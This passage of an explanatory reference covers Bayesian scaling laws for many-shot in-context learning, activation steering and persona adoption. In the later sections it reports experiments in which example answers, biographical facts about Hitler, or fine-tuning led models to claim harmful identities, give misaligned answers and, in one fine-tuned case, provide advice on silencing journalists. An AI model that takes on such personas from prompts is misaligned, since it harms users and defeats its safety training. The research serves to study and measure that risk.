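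To prevent this, Arora and colleagues *tie* parameters, forcing several of them to share one value. In the tied law, the demonstrated task gives its own examples probability P+, and all other tasks together give them probability P−. The demonstrated task has prior ρ+, and the other tasks' priors add up to ρ−. This reduces the number of parameters to 3M, or 15 for five tasks. In forecasts of the synthetic curves from their first 5%, the untied law had more than three times the error of the tied one.

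The paper describes the tying inconsistently. In the main text, the shared value belongs to the task used to score the examples, but in the appendix it belongs to the task they came from. Only the appendix version reduces the sum to exactly two terms. The difference doesn't matter for the persona questionnaires, where Arora and colleagues use just two tasks, one for answers that fit the trait and one for answers that don't. Each curve then has only one wrong task, so tying has no effect.

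They also force P− to be smaller than P+. Without this constraint, swapping the labels of the two tasks would give the same curve. The constraint made the fits slightly worse but easier to interpret.

Their last change is an efficiency coefficient κ, which multiplies the number of shots:

p(n) = [ρ+·(P+)^(κn+1) + ρ−·(P−)^(κn+1)] / [ρ+·(P+)^(κn) + ρ−·(P−)^(κn)]

Arora and colleagues give two reasons for adding the coefficient κ, which Bayes' rule doesn't have. Real models read token by token, so one example may cause several updates, and some examples are more informative than others. At κ = 1, the formula is exact Bayesian updating, and at κ = 0.05 it describes a learner that counts twenty examples as one. For any κ, each shot adds the same amount of evidence, however many came before it.

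### The S-curve

Arora and colleagues leave the law as a ratio of sums. A few lines of algebra show what shape it has. Let w be the posterior of the demonstrated task after n shots:

w = ρ+·(P+)^(κn) / [ρ+·(P+)^(κn) + ρ−·(P−)^(κn)]

The law is the average of P+ and P−, weighted by w and 1 − w, so p(n) = P− + (P+ − P−)·w. Dividing the top and bottom of w by its numerator gives

w = 1 / [1 + (ρ−/ρ+)·(P−/P+)^(κn)]

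This is the sigmoid function σ applied to the log posterior odds. The whole law is therefore

p(n) = P− + (P+ − P−)·σ( ln(ρ+/ρ−) + κ·n·ln(P+/P−) )

Inside the sigmoid is a straight line in n, whose intercept is the log prior odds and whose slope is κ times the log Bayes factor of one example. Outside it, P− and P+ set the bottom and top of the S. Each parameter affects a different part of the curve:

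- **P+ is the ceiling.** With enough shots, the model gives the demonstrated answer as often as the demonstrated task would. If P+ is below 1, the NLL can't fall below −ln P+.
- **P− is the floor.** The curve starts at ρ+·P+ + ρ−·P−, which is close to P− if the demonstrated task has a small prior.
- **The prior shifts the curve sideways.** The two sides are equally likely at N* = ln(ρ−/ρ+) / [κ·ln(P+/P−)] shots, where p is halfway between floor and ceiling.
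- **κ stretches or compresses it.** Doubling κ halves the number of shots needed to reach any point on the curve.

The table shows these effects for P+ = 0.9 and P− = 0.05.

| Shots | ρ+ = 0.01, κ = 0.1 | ρ+ = 0.001, κ = 0.1 | ρ+ = 0.01, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
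| 40 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Making the prior ten times lower delays the rise by eight shots but doesn't change its shape. At zero shots, the two priors give almost the same probability, 0.06 and 0.05, because the floor masks the difference. A small prior is therefore much easier to estimate from the timing of the rise than from a zero-shot measurement. The table also shows the plateau that the plain power law lacks, since the first few shots barely change the probability when the prior is small.

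Without κ, the ceiling and the floor would fix the Bayes factor of one example, and so how steeply the curve rises. With P+ = 0.9 and P− = 0.05, each example would add ln 18, or 2.9, to the log odds, and a task with a prior of 0.01 would overtake its rival after 1.6 examples. Questionnaire curves rise far more slowly. Arora and colleagues' fits for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave κ between 0.026 and 0.067 on the three persona questionnaires, so each answer added about 3% to 7% of the log odds that the fitted probabilities imply.

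Several updates per example would push κ above 1, so they can't explain these values. Uninformative examples might explain them, but each answer is a single word that either fits the persona or doesn't, and the fitted P+ was above 0.98. It seems more likely that the model gives each answer less weight than a Bayesian with these likelihoods would, or that the two-task picture is too simple. Either way, the law fits only because κ is free to vary, whereas exact Bayesian updating would have fixed it in advance.

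### A test with known priors

Researchers using GINC choose the true prior, so they can check the fitted numbers. Arora and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on GINC documents from five HMMs. Each document came from one HMM, chosen with equal probability, so each HMM had a true prior of 0.2. The networks had between one and 16 layers and between 8 and 114 million parameters. All were trained with about the same amount of computation, because the smaller ones were undertrained when every network saw the data equally often.

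Each test prompt was a series of sequences from one HMM, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long. At every shot, the researchers recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct last token. Networks with one or two layers didn't learn from the examples. For the others, the researchers fitted the Bayesian law to the curves of all five HMMs together, with one shared set of priors.

The fitted priors should be uniform, and they were "somewhat noisy but roughly uniform", getting closer to uniform as the sequences got longer. κ also rose with sequence length, especially in the larger networks. The theory of Xie and colleagues gives a reason for the rise in κ. Every token of a sequence carries evidence about the HMM, but P+ and P− describe only the last one. Only κ can account for the evidence in the earlier tokens, so longer sequences should have a larger κ.

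The κ result is more informative than the equal fitted priors, which are easy to recover. The same random procedure generated all five HMMs, and if their curves look alike, a formula whose priors must add up to one will give each a prior near 0.2, whether or not the network has anything like a prior. Unequal frequencies, such as 0.6 for one HMM and 0.1 for the others, would have been a harder test. But symmetry alone can't explain why further training on text from a single HMM eventually concentrated the fitted prior on that HMM.

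Some of the noise is expected. With a prior of 0.2, the curve starts a fifth of the way from floor to ceiling, so its flat lower part is missing. If P+ is 0.9 and P− is 0.1, for example, the zero-shot probability is 0.26, and how much of that comes from the prior and how much from the floor has to be estimated from the bend of the curve. Longer sequences probably reduce this ambiguity by making the curves steeper and clearer.

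Given only the first 5% of each curve in this data, the Bayesian law also predicted the rest with an error of 0.0493, lower than that of either power law. All the formulas did about equally well on the full curves.

### Evidence from other small networks

Other experiments with known sources have looked for Bayesian inference without fitting a many-shot curve. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes work by Shai and colleagues on an HMM with three hidden states. Predicting its next token optimally requires tracking the probability of each state given the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues found that transformers trained on such sequences encode something close to these probabilities in their last-layer activations, where a linear function can read them out. This finding is stronger evidence than a good fit, because it shows a posterior-like quantity inside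 the network. However, it concerns the current state of one known process, and a chatbot that adopts a persona would have to infer which of many processes it is reading.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies how small transformers infer the transition probabilities of Markov chains from sequences. Their behaviour matched one of four algorithms, depending on how many different chains they had trained on and for how long. All four are versions of the ideal Bayesian predictor, but they differ in their priors and in whether they use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of states. In the memorizing versions, the prior covers only the training chains.

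In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, one of the two modes of inference matches the exact Bayesian forecast over every possible task, including those that never occurred in training. The networks in GINC, by contrast, failed on new concepts, so small transformers evidently don't all learn the same kind of prior. A network can therefore be close to Bayesian and still have a prior that differs from the mix of sources in its training data. Even if the Bayesian account is right, a chatbot's fitted prior for narcissism needn't equal the share of narcissists in its training text.

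Arora and colleagues also cite alternatives to the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Some studies of small networks attribute it to gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction used in training, while others find that the algorithm varies with the task, model size and stage of training.

### What Arora and colleagues conclude

Arora and colleagues say in their abstract that they explain the many-shot curve "by showing that ICL approximates a Bayesian learner" (ICL is in-context learning). They are more cautious in their discussion, where they call the Bayesian interpretation compatible with real behaviour but not proven. They add that the theoretical proofs, including that of Xie and colleagues, rest on toy settings that vastly simplify natural language. They suggest that current models may lack the capacity for exact Bayesian reasoning over everything in a web-sized training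 set but might still behave approximately like Bayesians, which would explain why the paper's law works.

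## The case for discounted evidence about a persona

In Arora and colleagues' Bayesian scaling law, every shot adds the same amount of evidence for the demonstrated persona, and the efficiency coefficient κ sets that amount. In Bigelow and colleagues' *belief dynamics model*, each shot adds a little less than the one before. The rate of decline comes from the power laws that earlier researchers measured. The formula also has a term for activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour through its internal state instead of its prompt, so the formula covers both ways of inducing a persona at once.

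### A persona and its complement

The model compares two hypotheses, the target persona and its *complement*, which covers everything else the language model might do. As in the earlier two-persona example, the log odds of the target are the log prior odds plus the log Bayes factor, and the sigmoid function turns the log odds into a probability.

Bigelow and colleagues assume that a persona always gives its own answer, so their curve can run from 0 to 1 and needs no equivalent of P+ and P−, the ceiling and floor in the law of Arora and colleagues.

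The likelihoods come from Goodman and colleagues (2008), who studied how people learn rules from examples. Each label that contradicts a hypothesis lowers its log-likelihood by a fixed amount. In a many-shot prompt, every answer fits the target and contradicts the complement, so the target's log-likelihood stays at zero while the complement's drops by that amount with each shot. After n shots, the log Bayes factor is n times that amount.

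Because each persona answers each question independently, a Bayesian with these likelihoods gives the fortieth answer as much weight as the first, and the log odds rise linearly with n.

These likelihoods are crude. An ordinary character would agree with some of the narcissist's statements, so a matching answer should rarely count as fully contradicting the complement. This does little harm to the formula, because the weight of one unit of evidence is fitted to the data.

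### Where the discount comes from

Log odds that grow linearly rise too fast. To slow the growth, Bigelow and colleagues adapt a derivation by Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) that starts from the power law.

1. Write the NLL of the i-th answer as L(i) = L(∞) + A·i^(−α). L(∞) is the floor, and A plays the part of the intercept C in the formula of Anil and colleagues.
2. Add up the part above the floor for the first n answers. For α between 0 and 1, the sum A·(1 + 2^(−α) + … + n^(−α)) is close to the integral [A/(1−α)]·n^(1−α).
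3. The Bayesian above would have counted n units. Dividing the sum by n gives the discount factor, γ·n^(−α), with γ = A/(1−α).
4. Multiplying the n units by this factor gives the discounted log Bayes factor, γ·n^(1−α).

With A = 0.5 and α = 0.5, γ is 1 and the evidence after n shots is √n. By this formula, the first shot adds 1 to the log odds, the second 0.41, the sixteenth 0.13 and the hundredth 0.05. The integral slightly overstates the sum. At 16 shots it gives 4, while the terms add up to 3.33. The gap never exceeds 0.75 in this example, and a slightly different prior in the fit can offset most of it.

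The argument depends most on step 2, which uses the model's remaining surprise at an answer to measure how much that answer counts. In Bayes' rule, an answer's weight depends on how probable the answer is under each persona, not on the surprise of the model as a whole. The decline in weight therefore comes from measured curves, and whether a Bayesian could have a reason to discount evidence is a separate question. The derivation also doesn't reproduce the power law it starts from, because once the persona dominates, the NLL is roughly e^(−log odds) and so shrinks exponentially in n^(1−α).

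In the fits, γ and α are free parameters. The derivation gives the curve's shape but doesn't relate these parameters to the previously measured values of A and α.

γ probably depends on the language model as well as the data, because models differ in how far the same kind of evidence moves them. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, sixteen pieces of evidence on a scientific hypothesis moved the log odds towards the truth by about 1.0 for Qwen3 without its reasoning mode, but by about 0.3 for Claude Opus 5. (The paper gives these shifts in decibans, a base-10 logarithmic unit.) Persona demonstrations may behave differently from scientific evidence, but a threefold difference makes it unlikely that one γ fits all models.

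### Steering as a change of prior

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the *activations*. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to these numbers while the model runs and leaves the prompt and the weights alone. Bigelow and colleagues used a common version called *contrastive activation addition*:

1. Run the model on questions followed by the persona's answer, and again on questions followed by the opposite answer, and record the activations at the last token.
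2. Subtract the average of the opposite answers from the average of the persona's answers. The difference is a vector d that points towards the persona.
3. In a new run, add m·d to the activations at one layer. The number m is the steering strength, and a negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

Bigelow and colleagues steered each model at every second layer, with strengths of −1, 0 and 1. Steering worked best at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B, and had no clear effect at most other layers.

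Their reason for treating steering as a change of prior rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space and the concept's strength as the position along that direction. Suppose a simple classifier can read the model's belief in a persona from that position, with log odds that increase linearly with the position. Adding m·d then moves the position by a fixed distance and the log odds by a fixed amount, a·m. This shift is the same whatever the prompt contains, so it belongs in the prior, the part of the log odds that doesn't depend on the prompt. For example, a vector for happiness should make a model sound happier even when the prompt is gloomy.

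In theory, a equals the squared length of the true concept vector, but nobody has that vector, so a is also a fitted number.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) also supports the linear shift, using a simplified mathematical model of a network. In this model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially with steering strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The factor depends on the token but not on the prompt, so at a given strength, steering multiplies the ratio of Yes to No by the same amount whatever the initial ratio. This is a constant shift in log odds.

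Other results are harder to fit into this picture. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracks a model's belief in concepts such as happiness and sadness while it reads a story. The effect of steering varied systematically with the size of the vector, but steering for sadness also changed the model's belief in anger. Steering towards one character with a real vector can also raise the prior of its neighbours. A formula with a single complement can't represent this, because it groups all the neighbours together in the complement.

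The timing of steering also matters. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) notes that Bigelow and colleagues steer the model throughout the pass in which it reads the demonstrations. Their formula doesn't cover a change to the activations that is made once and then removed.

Bigelow and colleagues also report a result that went against their intuition. They computed steering vectors for psychopathy in Llama-3.1-8B from prompts that already contained several shots. After they scaled all vectors to the same length, those from many shots had a weaker effect than the vector from a single question. Adding just one example sharply changed the vector's direction. If demonstrations and steering moved the model along the same line, vectors from longer prompts should have pointed the same way as the single-question vector. The team does not explain the result.

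### The formula and the crossover point

The complete formula has four fitted numbers:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·n^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds without steering, a·m is the effect of steering, and γ·n^(1−α) is the discounted evidence. A sigmoid turns the result into the probability of a matching answer. Some of the paper's intermediate equations put minus signs before these terms, partly because its appendix writes the sigmoid the other way round. The version above is the final one, which the paper fits.

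The *crossover point* N* is the number of shots at which the target becomes more likely than its complement. There the log odds are zero, so we can solve for n:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With m = 0, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the exponent 1/(1−α) is 2. A prior of b = −4, a probability of about 0.02, puts the crossover point N* at 4² = 16. A prior of b = −6, a probability of about 0.0025, puts it at 6² = 36. Without the discount (α = 0), the crossover points would be 4 and 6. The table shows the probability of a matching answer in each case.

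| Shots | b = −4, discounted | b = −6, discounted | b = −4, no discount | b = −6, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a discount, it takes two more shots to offset lowering the prior from −4 to −6. With the discount, it takes twenty more, because each further unit of evidence requires more shots than the last. The discount also slows the rise in probability. At b = −4, the probability takes 32 shots to go from 0.12 to 0.88, compared with four (from two shots to six) without the discount.

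Steering also moves the crossover by changing the starting log odds. If a = 2 and b = −4, a strength of 1 raises the starting log odds to −2 and lowers N* from 16 to 4. A strength of −1 lowers them to −6 and raises N* to 36. At m = 2 the two hypotheses are equally likely before the first shot, and above that the formula gives no crossover point because the target is already more likely. A small change in steering can therefore determine whether a prompt of a given length flips the model's answers. Bigelow and colleagues plot this with strength on one axis and shots on the other, showing a boundary between two regions of behaviour.

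N* depends on b and γ only through their ratio, so if the prior is twice as far below zero and the evidence is twice as strong, the crossover stays the same but the rise around it is steeper.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reuses the crossover formula to study language models that learn the structure of a graph from their prompt, with several candidate structures in competition. Each structure has its own b, γ and α. The prior b starts from a shared baseline and falls as the structure gets more complex, so the model needs a longer prompt before it adopts a complicated graph. The paper aims to distinguish models that infer structure from models that copy recent tokens. A good fit to the formula isn't enough to distinguish them, because copying could also produce a smooth S-shaped curve.

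Bigelow and colleagues list the restriction to two hypotheses among the limitations of their work. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* extends the persona set-up to several characters at once. It treats the statements in the prompt as samples from one of them and reads a weight for each persona from the network's hidden states as the statements accumulate. In its Llama model, the weight of the demonstrated persona stood out most in layer 6.

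### The experiments

The main experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the five low-prior questionnaires, which cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, Bigelow and colleagues used 33 steering strengths between −10 and 10, mostly in steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1. They tested every strength at the same 25 shot counts from 0 to 128, with 100 random sequences at each count, giving 82,500 measurements per persona for each language model.

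They fitted the formula to 29 of the strengths, the number that remains without the extremes of ±5 and ±10. Averaging over the 100 sequences left 725 values for each persona, and they fitted four parameters to these. Many of the values lie on the plateau near 1, so the researchers weighted the data by shot count to keep the plateau from dominating the fit.

To test the formula, they divided the 29 strengths into ten groups of neighbouring values and predicted each group after fitting the formula to the other nine. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 across the five personas, and the correlation for crossover points was 0.97. They also ran the test on other models and tasks.

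| Model and task | Correlation, all held-out values | Correlation, N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five low-prior personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, higher-prior traits such as an interest in science | 0.87 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, financial news with swapped labels | 0.96 | not reported |

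With four parameters fitted to 725 values, overfitting is a minor worry, and the choice of what to hold out matters more. Most of the held-out steering strengths lie between strengths used in the fit, and their curves cover the same 0 to 128 shots. The test therefore shows mainly that steering shifts the curve smoothly and predictably. It gives less information about whether evidence keeps growing as n^(1−α) in longer prompts. A correlation also ignores constant errors, so it would still be 1 if every prediction were exactly 0.1 too high.

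The crossover points are the stricter check, because a curve can fit both plateaus well and still put the transition in the wrong place. Qwen's 0.91 is the weakest of the three results, but still high for a quantity that can vary over two orders of magnitude.

The measured curves had the form the formula requires. Plotted against n^(1−α), the probability of a matching answer followed a sigmoid. Positive steering shifted the curve towards fewer shots and negative steering towards more. With the number of shots fixed, the probability also followed a sigmoid as steering strength varied, within ±3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism and ±1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. The effect breaks down at larger strengths. Narcissism reacted least to small steering strengths and needed more shots to cross over than the other personas. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model has a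 weaker signal for this trait, which would slow its response to both steering and added shots.

The larger Llama needed only a few examples to match a persona, while the smaller models often needed many more. Llama-3.1-8B needed substantially more examples for the task with swapped labels than for the personas. The formula can describe both differences with different values of b and γ, but it does not predict them.

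### Personas from harmless facts

All of these models date from 2024, and the examples in the prompt have the same form as the question that follows. In early 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, included newer models and no longer required the examples to match the question's form. In their post on the forum LessWrong, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, they gave models harmless questions and answers about the life of a historical figure, mainly Adolf Hitler. One answer places his birth in Austria near the German border, but no single answer identifies him.

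They then asked two sets of five questions that the facts did not answer. The identity questions asked for the model's name, its parents' names, its town and its year of birth. The alignment questions were open-ended, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times at each number of facts, which gave 100 answers per set, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

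On Llama 3.3 70B, the share of answers that claimed to be Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve, reaching half at about six facts and nearly all at fifteen. The average alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100, although elsewhere the post gives 20–30 for 32 facts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 levelled off at claiming to be Hitler in about 90% of answers, and its alignment score stayed at 70–80. Qwen3-Next 80B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, both from 2025, followed similar curves but needed more facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's alignment score fell only from about 91 to 74.

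The post reports that the belief dynamics formula fits the identity curve well. This is weaker evidence than the correlations above, because each point comes from 100 sampled answers. Near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so several S-shaped formulas would also fit.

In this design, the right name appears nowhere in the prompt, so a model can't do well just by copying the pattern of earlier answers, as it can on a questionnaire. It has to combine the facts and identify the person, which brings the result much closer to inference about a hidden cause.

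Berczi and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian selection between broad and narrow hypotheses. A narrow hypothesis changes the answer to one question, while a broad one, such as a whole person, accounts for the birthplace, the taste in music and the daily habits together. Each fact alone fits millions of people, but few people fit all of them. Averaged over everything it allows, the broad hypothesis gives the whole set of facts a higher probability than a set of unrelated narrow hypotheses would, so Bayes' rule comes to favour it even if its prior is low. In an earlier draft of the post, Berczi, Kim and colleagues write the log odds of a persona as the sum of terms for the prior, fine-tuning and the facts in the prompt.

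The team tested part of this sum on GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned it on the same facts, then gave it prompts containing contrary answers, in which the speaker is an AI without a birthplace or a body. After two passes through the training data, the model claimed to be Hitler in 71% of its identity answers, and the contrary answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it claimed to be Hitler in 99%, and the contrary answers recovered 14%.

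A sum of log odds produces this pattern. If the contrary answers add −3 to the log odds, they lower a probability of 0.71 to 0.11, but one of 0.99 only to 0.83. However, when a model had trained for only one or two passes, four or eight contrary answers raised the share of Hitler answers, which no fixed amount of contrary evidence can do. One proposed explanation is that the question-and-answer form reminded the model of its fine-tuning data. The form would then be evidence for the persona, which a Bayesian account allows, but this explanation was proposed after the result was known.

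Up to 90 answers about German cities, Israeli dishes or the names of birds produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues see this as support for the Bayesian account, because Bayes' rule cannot select a character that the training data never made available. But we would expect the same result without Bayes' rule, since a list of dishes doesn't point to a particular person.

Kim, Berczi and Ududec later extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models. Adoption of the persona's identity again rose along an S-shaped curve, passing 50% between 3 and 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless personas with almost no misalignment, but those given harmful personas expressed the personas' views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time.

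### Does the model infer a request to role-play?

A reader of the LessWrong post tried some of the experiments on Llama 3.3 70B with a different prompt layout, and got answers that talked about the person in the facts instead of speaking as him. With 15 facts, one reply said the user seemed to be compiling someone's profile. The reader suspected that the model infers what the user wants and plays along, in which case the experiment would show a kind of instruction following rather than persona selection.

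Berczi and colleagues had seen the same replies and accepted most of this, agreeing that personas from examples are largely role-play. But they argued that role-play is another way of taking on a persona, since the model adopts the character and, in many cases, its typical behaviour, and that the only difference might be whether the model is "aware" that it is playing someone. Their early experiments suggested that fine-tuning produces personas that are "realized" to a larger degree. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "realized" for a character that a system has become and doesn't merely perform.

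The objection changes only the hypotheses in the formula. The model may be weighing "the user wants a narcissist's answers" against "the user wants the usual answers", rather than "the speaker is a narcissist" against "the speaker is someone else". Both versions start with low odds that rise with every example, and the same four numbers would fit either. But under the first version, b would describe how rare such requests are, not the model's own leanings. The questionnaires are open to this reading as well, because after forty answers in character, a cooperative assistant has good reason to think that the user wants the next answer in character too.

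Tests that put the character under pressure can separate the two better than a curve can. *Personascope: Measuring how deeply LLMs adopt personas* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) ran 30 test prompts on GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, using the personas of Voldemort, Darth Vader, Stalin and Marie Curie. Some prompts asked the model to step out of character, and others asked for harmful advice. The paper classed all 24 set-ups with plain examples (four personas on three models, each with 4 and with 32 examples) as surface role-play. The models readily gave the character's name but dropped it when asked who was really speaking. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort and then declined to explain how a leader could silence journalists. After fine-tuning, it introduced itself in almost the same words and gave advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly departed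 from its usual behaviour.

Most of these scores rest on eight samples, and they depend heavily on wording. In one group of personas, the rate at which models acknowledged playing a part fell from 95% to 45% when open questions replaced leading ones. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 80% that Kim and colleagues report for harmful characters, although a model playing a villain may give an opinion on an open question and still refuse to give advice on a harmful request.

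In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 biographical facts about each of 15 characters. One was Darwin, who would have accepted the false claim that a substance called the aether carries light waves. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads from the model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. After receiving the facts, the model answered in character more often, but its internal representation of what is true changed little.

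False statements that the character would have believed kept higher probe scores than false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The gap was 0.46 with 32 facts, against 0.86 with a prompt that described the character. Neither neutral facts nor a mix of facts from different characters produced this gap. A Bayesian account predicts this dependence on coherence, since mixed facts favour no particular character. But we would equally expect it if the model had worked out which character it was supposed to play. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in the text, which would change with the character whether or not the model believed the statement.

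## Does Bayes' rule predict a power law?

Bayes' rule specifies how a learner reweights its hypotheses but not which ones it starts with, and the shape of the many-shot curve depends on those starting hypotheses. NLL should fall exponentially if the learner chooses between two fixed personas, and almost exactly as a power law if it estimates how often the matching answer occurs. Calculations not attributed to a source are this reference's own.

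### Two fixed personas

In the earlier two-persona example, the target has a prior of 0.01 and each matching answer divides the odds against it by four. The probability left on the alternative is about 0.0015 after 8 shots and 0.00000002 after 16. The NLL approaches its floor, F = −ln P+, at the same rate:

NLL − F ≈ (1 − P−/P+) · (ρ−/ρ+) · (P−/P+)ⁿ

A power law with α = 0.5 falls by only 29% between 8 and 16 shots. On log-log axes, the exponential has a slope of −n·ln 4, which is about −11 at 8 shots and −22 at 16.

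The efficiency coefficient κ in Arora and colleagues' law slows this fall but doesn't turn it into a power law. With P+ = 0.9, P− = 0.05 and κ = 0.05, the log-log slope is still about −9 at 64 shots and twice that at 128.

With more personas, the NLL falls more gradually, as a sum of exponentials, and the rival most similar to the target disappears last. If a rival gives the matching answer with probability 0.75 and the target gives it with probability 0.8, the rival's relative weight halves only about every eleven shots. Rivals with graded similarity to the target could make the curve look like a power law for a while, but as long as the set of rivals is finite and fixed, the curve eventually becomes exponential.

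There is also a limit that holds for any set of rivals. A Bayesian's probability for a whole series of answers is an average over its hypotheses, so it is at least the target's prior times the probability that the target would give those answers. Taking logarithms gives

total NLL ≤ total NLL of someone who knew the persona from the start + ln(1/ρ+)

With a prior of 0.01, the excess NLL therefore cannot add up to more than 4.6, however long the prompt is. The sum of a power law with exponent 1 or less has no such limit. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, it passes 4.6 at the ninth answer. With C = 4, the sum over 128 answers is about 85, which an exact Bayesian could produce only if the persona's prior were below one in 10³⁶.

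So an exact Bayesian can't follow such a power law indefinitely if the demonstrated persona is already one of its hypotheses, with a prior of its own. This limit doesn't apply to a model that has to piece the character together from the answers.

### An unknown rate

A learner without ready-made personas could assume that the speaker gives the matching answer at some rate θ and initially treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

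1. A speaker with rate θ gives n matching answers in a row with probability θⁿ.
2. After seeing them, the learner's probability density for θ is (n+1)·θⁿ, which piles up near 1 as n grows.
3. The probability of another matching answer is the average of θ under this density, (n+1)/(n+2).

The NLL is therefore ln((n+2)/(n+1)), which is very close to 1/(n + 1.5). It is 0.105 at 8 shots, 0.057 at 16 and 0.0077 at 128. Each doubling of n roughly halves it, as in a power law with exponent 1. The approximation is a bounded power law with n_c = 1.5, so this learner also produces a short plateau at the start.

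It begins at a probability of 0.5, but the personas in many-shot experiments usually begin much lower. A prior against the behaviour corrects this. If the learner starts as though it had already seen *a* matching and *b* contrary answers, the probability of a match after n shots is (n + a)/(n + a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the probability starts at 0.01 and reaches one half after about ten shots. For large n, the NLL is about 9.9/n. A stronger prior against the behaviour raises the intercept but leaves the exponent at 1. When *a* is small, this is the same arithmetic as diluting the start token in an attention head, with *b* in place of n_c.

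The same kind of network can adopt either set of hypotheses, depending on its training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares two ideal Bayesian predictors with small transformers trained on sequences of coloured balls drawn from urns, each with its own mix of colours. The *memorizing predictor* has a prior only over the urns in the training set, and the *generalizing predictor* has a prior over every possible urn. Networks behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few urns and like the generalizing predictor when trained on many.

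Both predictors follow Bayes' rule exactly, but by the calculations above they should have different many-shot curves. The memorizing predictor's NLL should approach its floor exponentially once there are enough balls to tell the urns apart. With eight colours, the generalizing predictor's excess NLL should fall as about 3.5/n. Wurgaft and colleagues used the same pair of predictors for linear regression and classification and got similar results.

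A chatbot's training text contains an enormous variety of people, so we might expect its curves to look more like the generalizing predictor's. If so, we shouldn't expect an exponential curve from a Bayesian chatbot, but the power-law exponent would still be 1.

### Exponents below 1

Bayesian learners can also have exponents below 1. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) studies the best possible prediction of a series of data. Its learning curve is the average number of bits needed to encode the next data point, minus the number needed with perfect knowledge. Apart from the unit, this is the NLL above its floor.

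*Predictive information* is the information that the past of a series carries about its future, and the learning curve is the rate at which it grows. Bialek and colleagues found that predictive information can behave in three ways as the series gets longer. The last column of the table gives the many-shot learner that corresponds to each.

| Predictive information after n examples | NLL above its floor | Example of a learner |
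|---|---|---|
| Stays finite | Falls faster than 1/n | Chooses among a few fixed personas |
| Grows as (K/2)·ln n | K/(2n), exponent 1 | Estimates K unknown numbers |
| Grows as n^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1 | Falls as n^(−α) | Estimates a whole unknown function |

They illustrated this with simulated chains of a billion spins, tiny magnets that point up or down and influence each other. When the strength of the influence was fixed, predictive information stayed constant, because only the previous spin mattered and there was nothing to learn. When they reset the strength at random every 400,000 spins, a reader of the chain had one number to estimate, and predictive information grew logarithmically. In the last chain, distant spins also influenced each other, with strengths reset in the same way. A reader could then detect ever weaker influences from longer stretches, and predictive information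 grew as a power law.

The exponent depends on how much of the learner's prior lies close to the truth. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures a candidate's distance from the truth as the average evidence per example against it. After n examples, the candidate keeps a weight of about e^(−nD), so as n grows, the remaining weight shifts to candidates closer to the truth. With K unknown numbers, the share of the prior within distance D of the truth shrinks as D^(K/2), which gives K/(2n).

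(The unknown rate above gave 1/n, not 1/(2n), although it is a single number. A speaker who always matches is at the very edge of the range of rates, where the divergence grows in proportion to the error and not to its square, so the rate counts as two numbers.)

Suppose instead that close candidates are far rarer, and their share of the prior shrinks as e^(−B/D^μ) for positive constants B and μ. After n examples, the weight then concentrates at the distance D that minimizes nD + B/D^μ. This distance, which is also the excess NLL, shrinks as n^(−1/(μ+1)). The exponent is 0.5 when μ = 1, and a suitable μ can give any exponent between 0 and 1.

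It matters whether many-shot experiments meet the conditions for these results:

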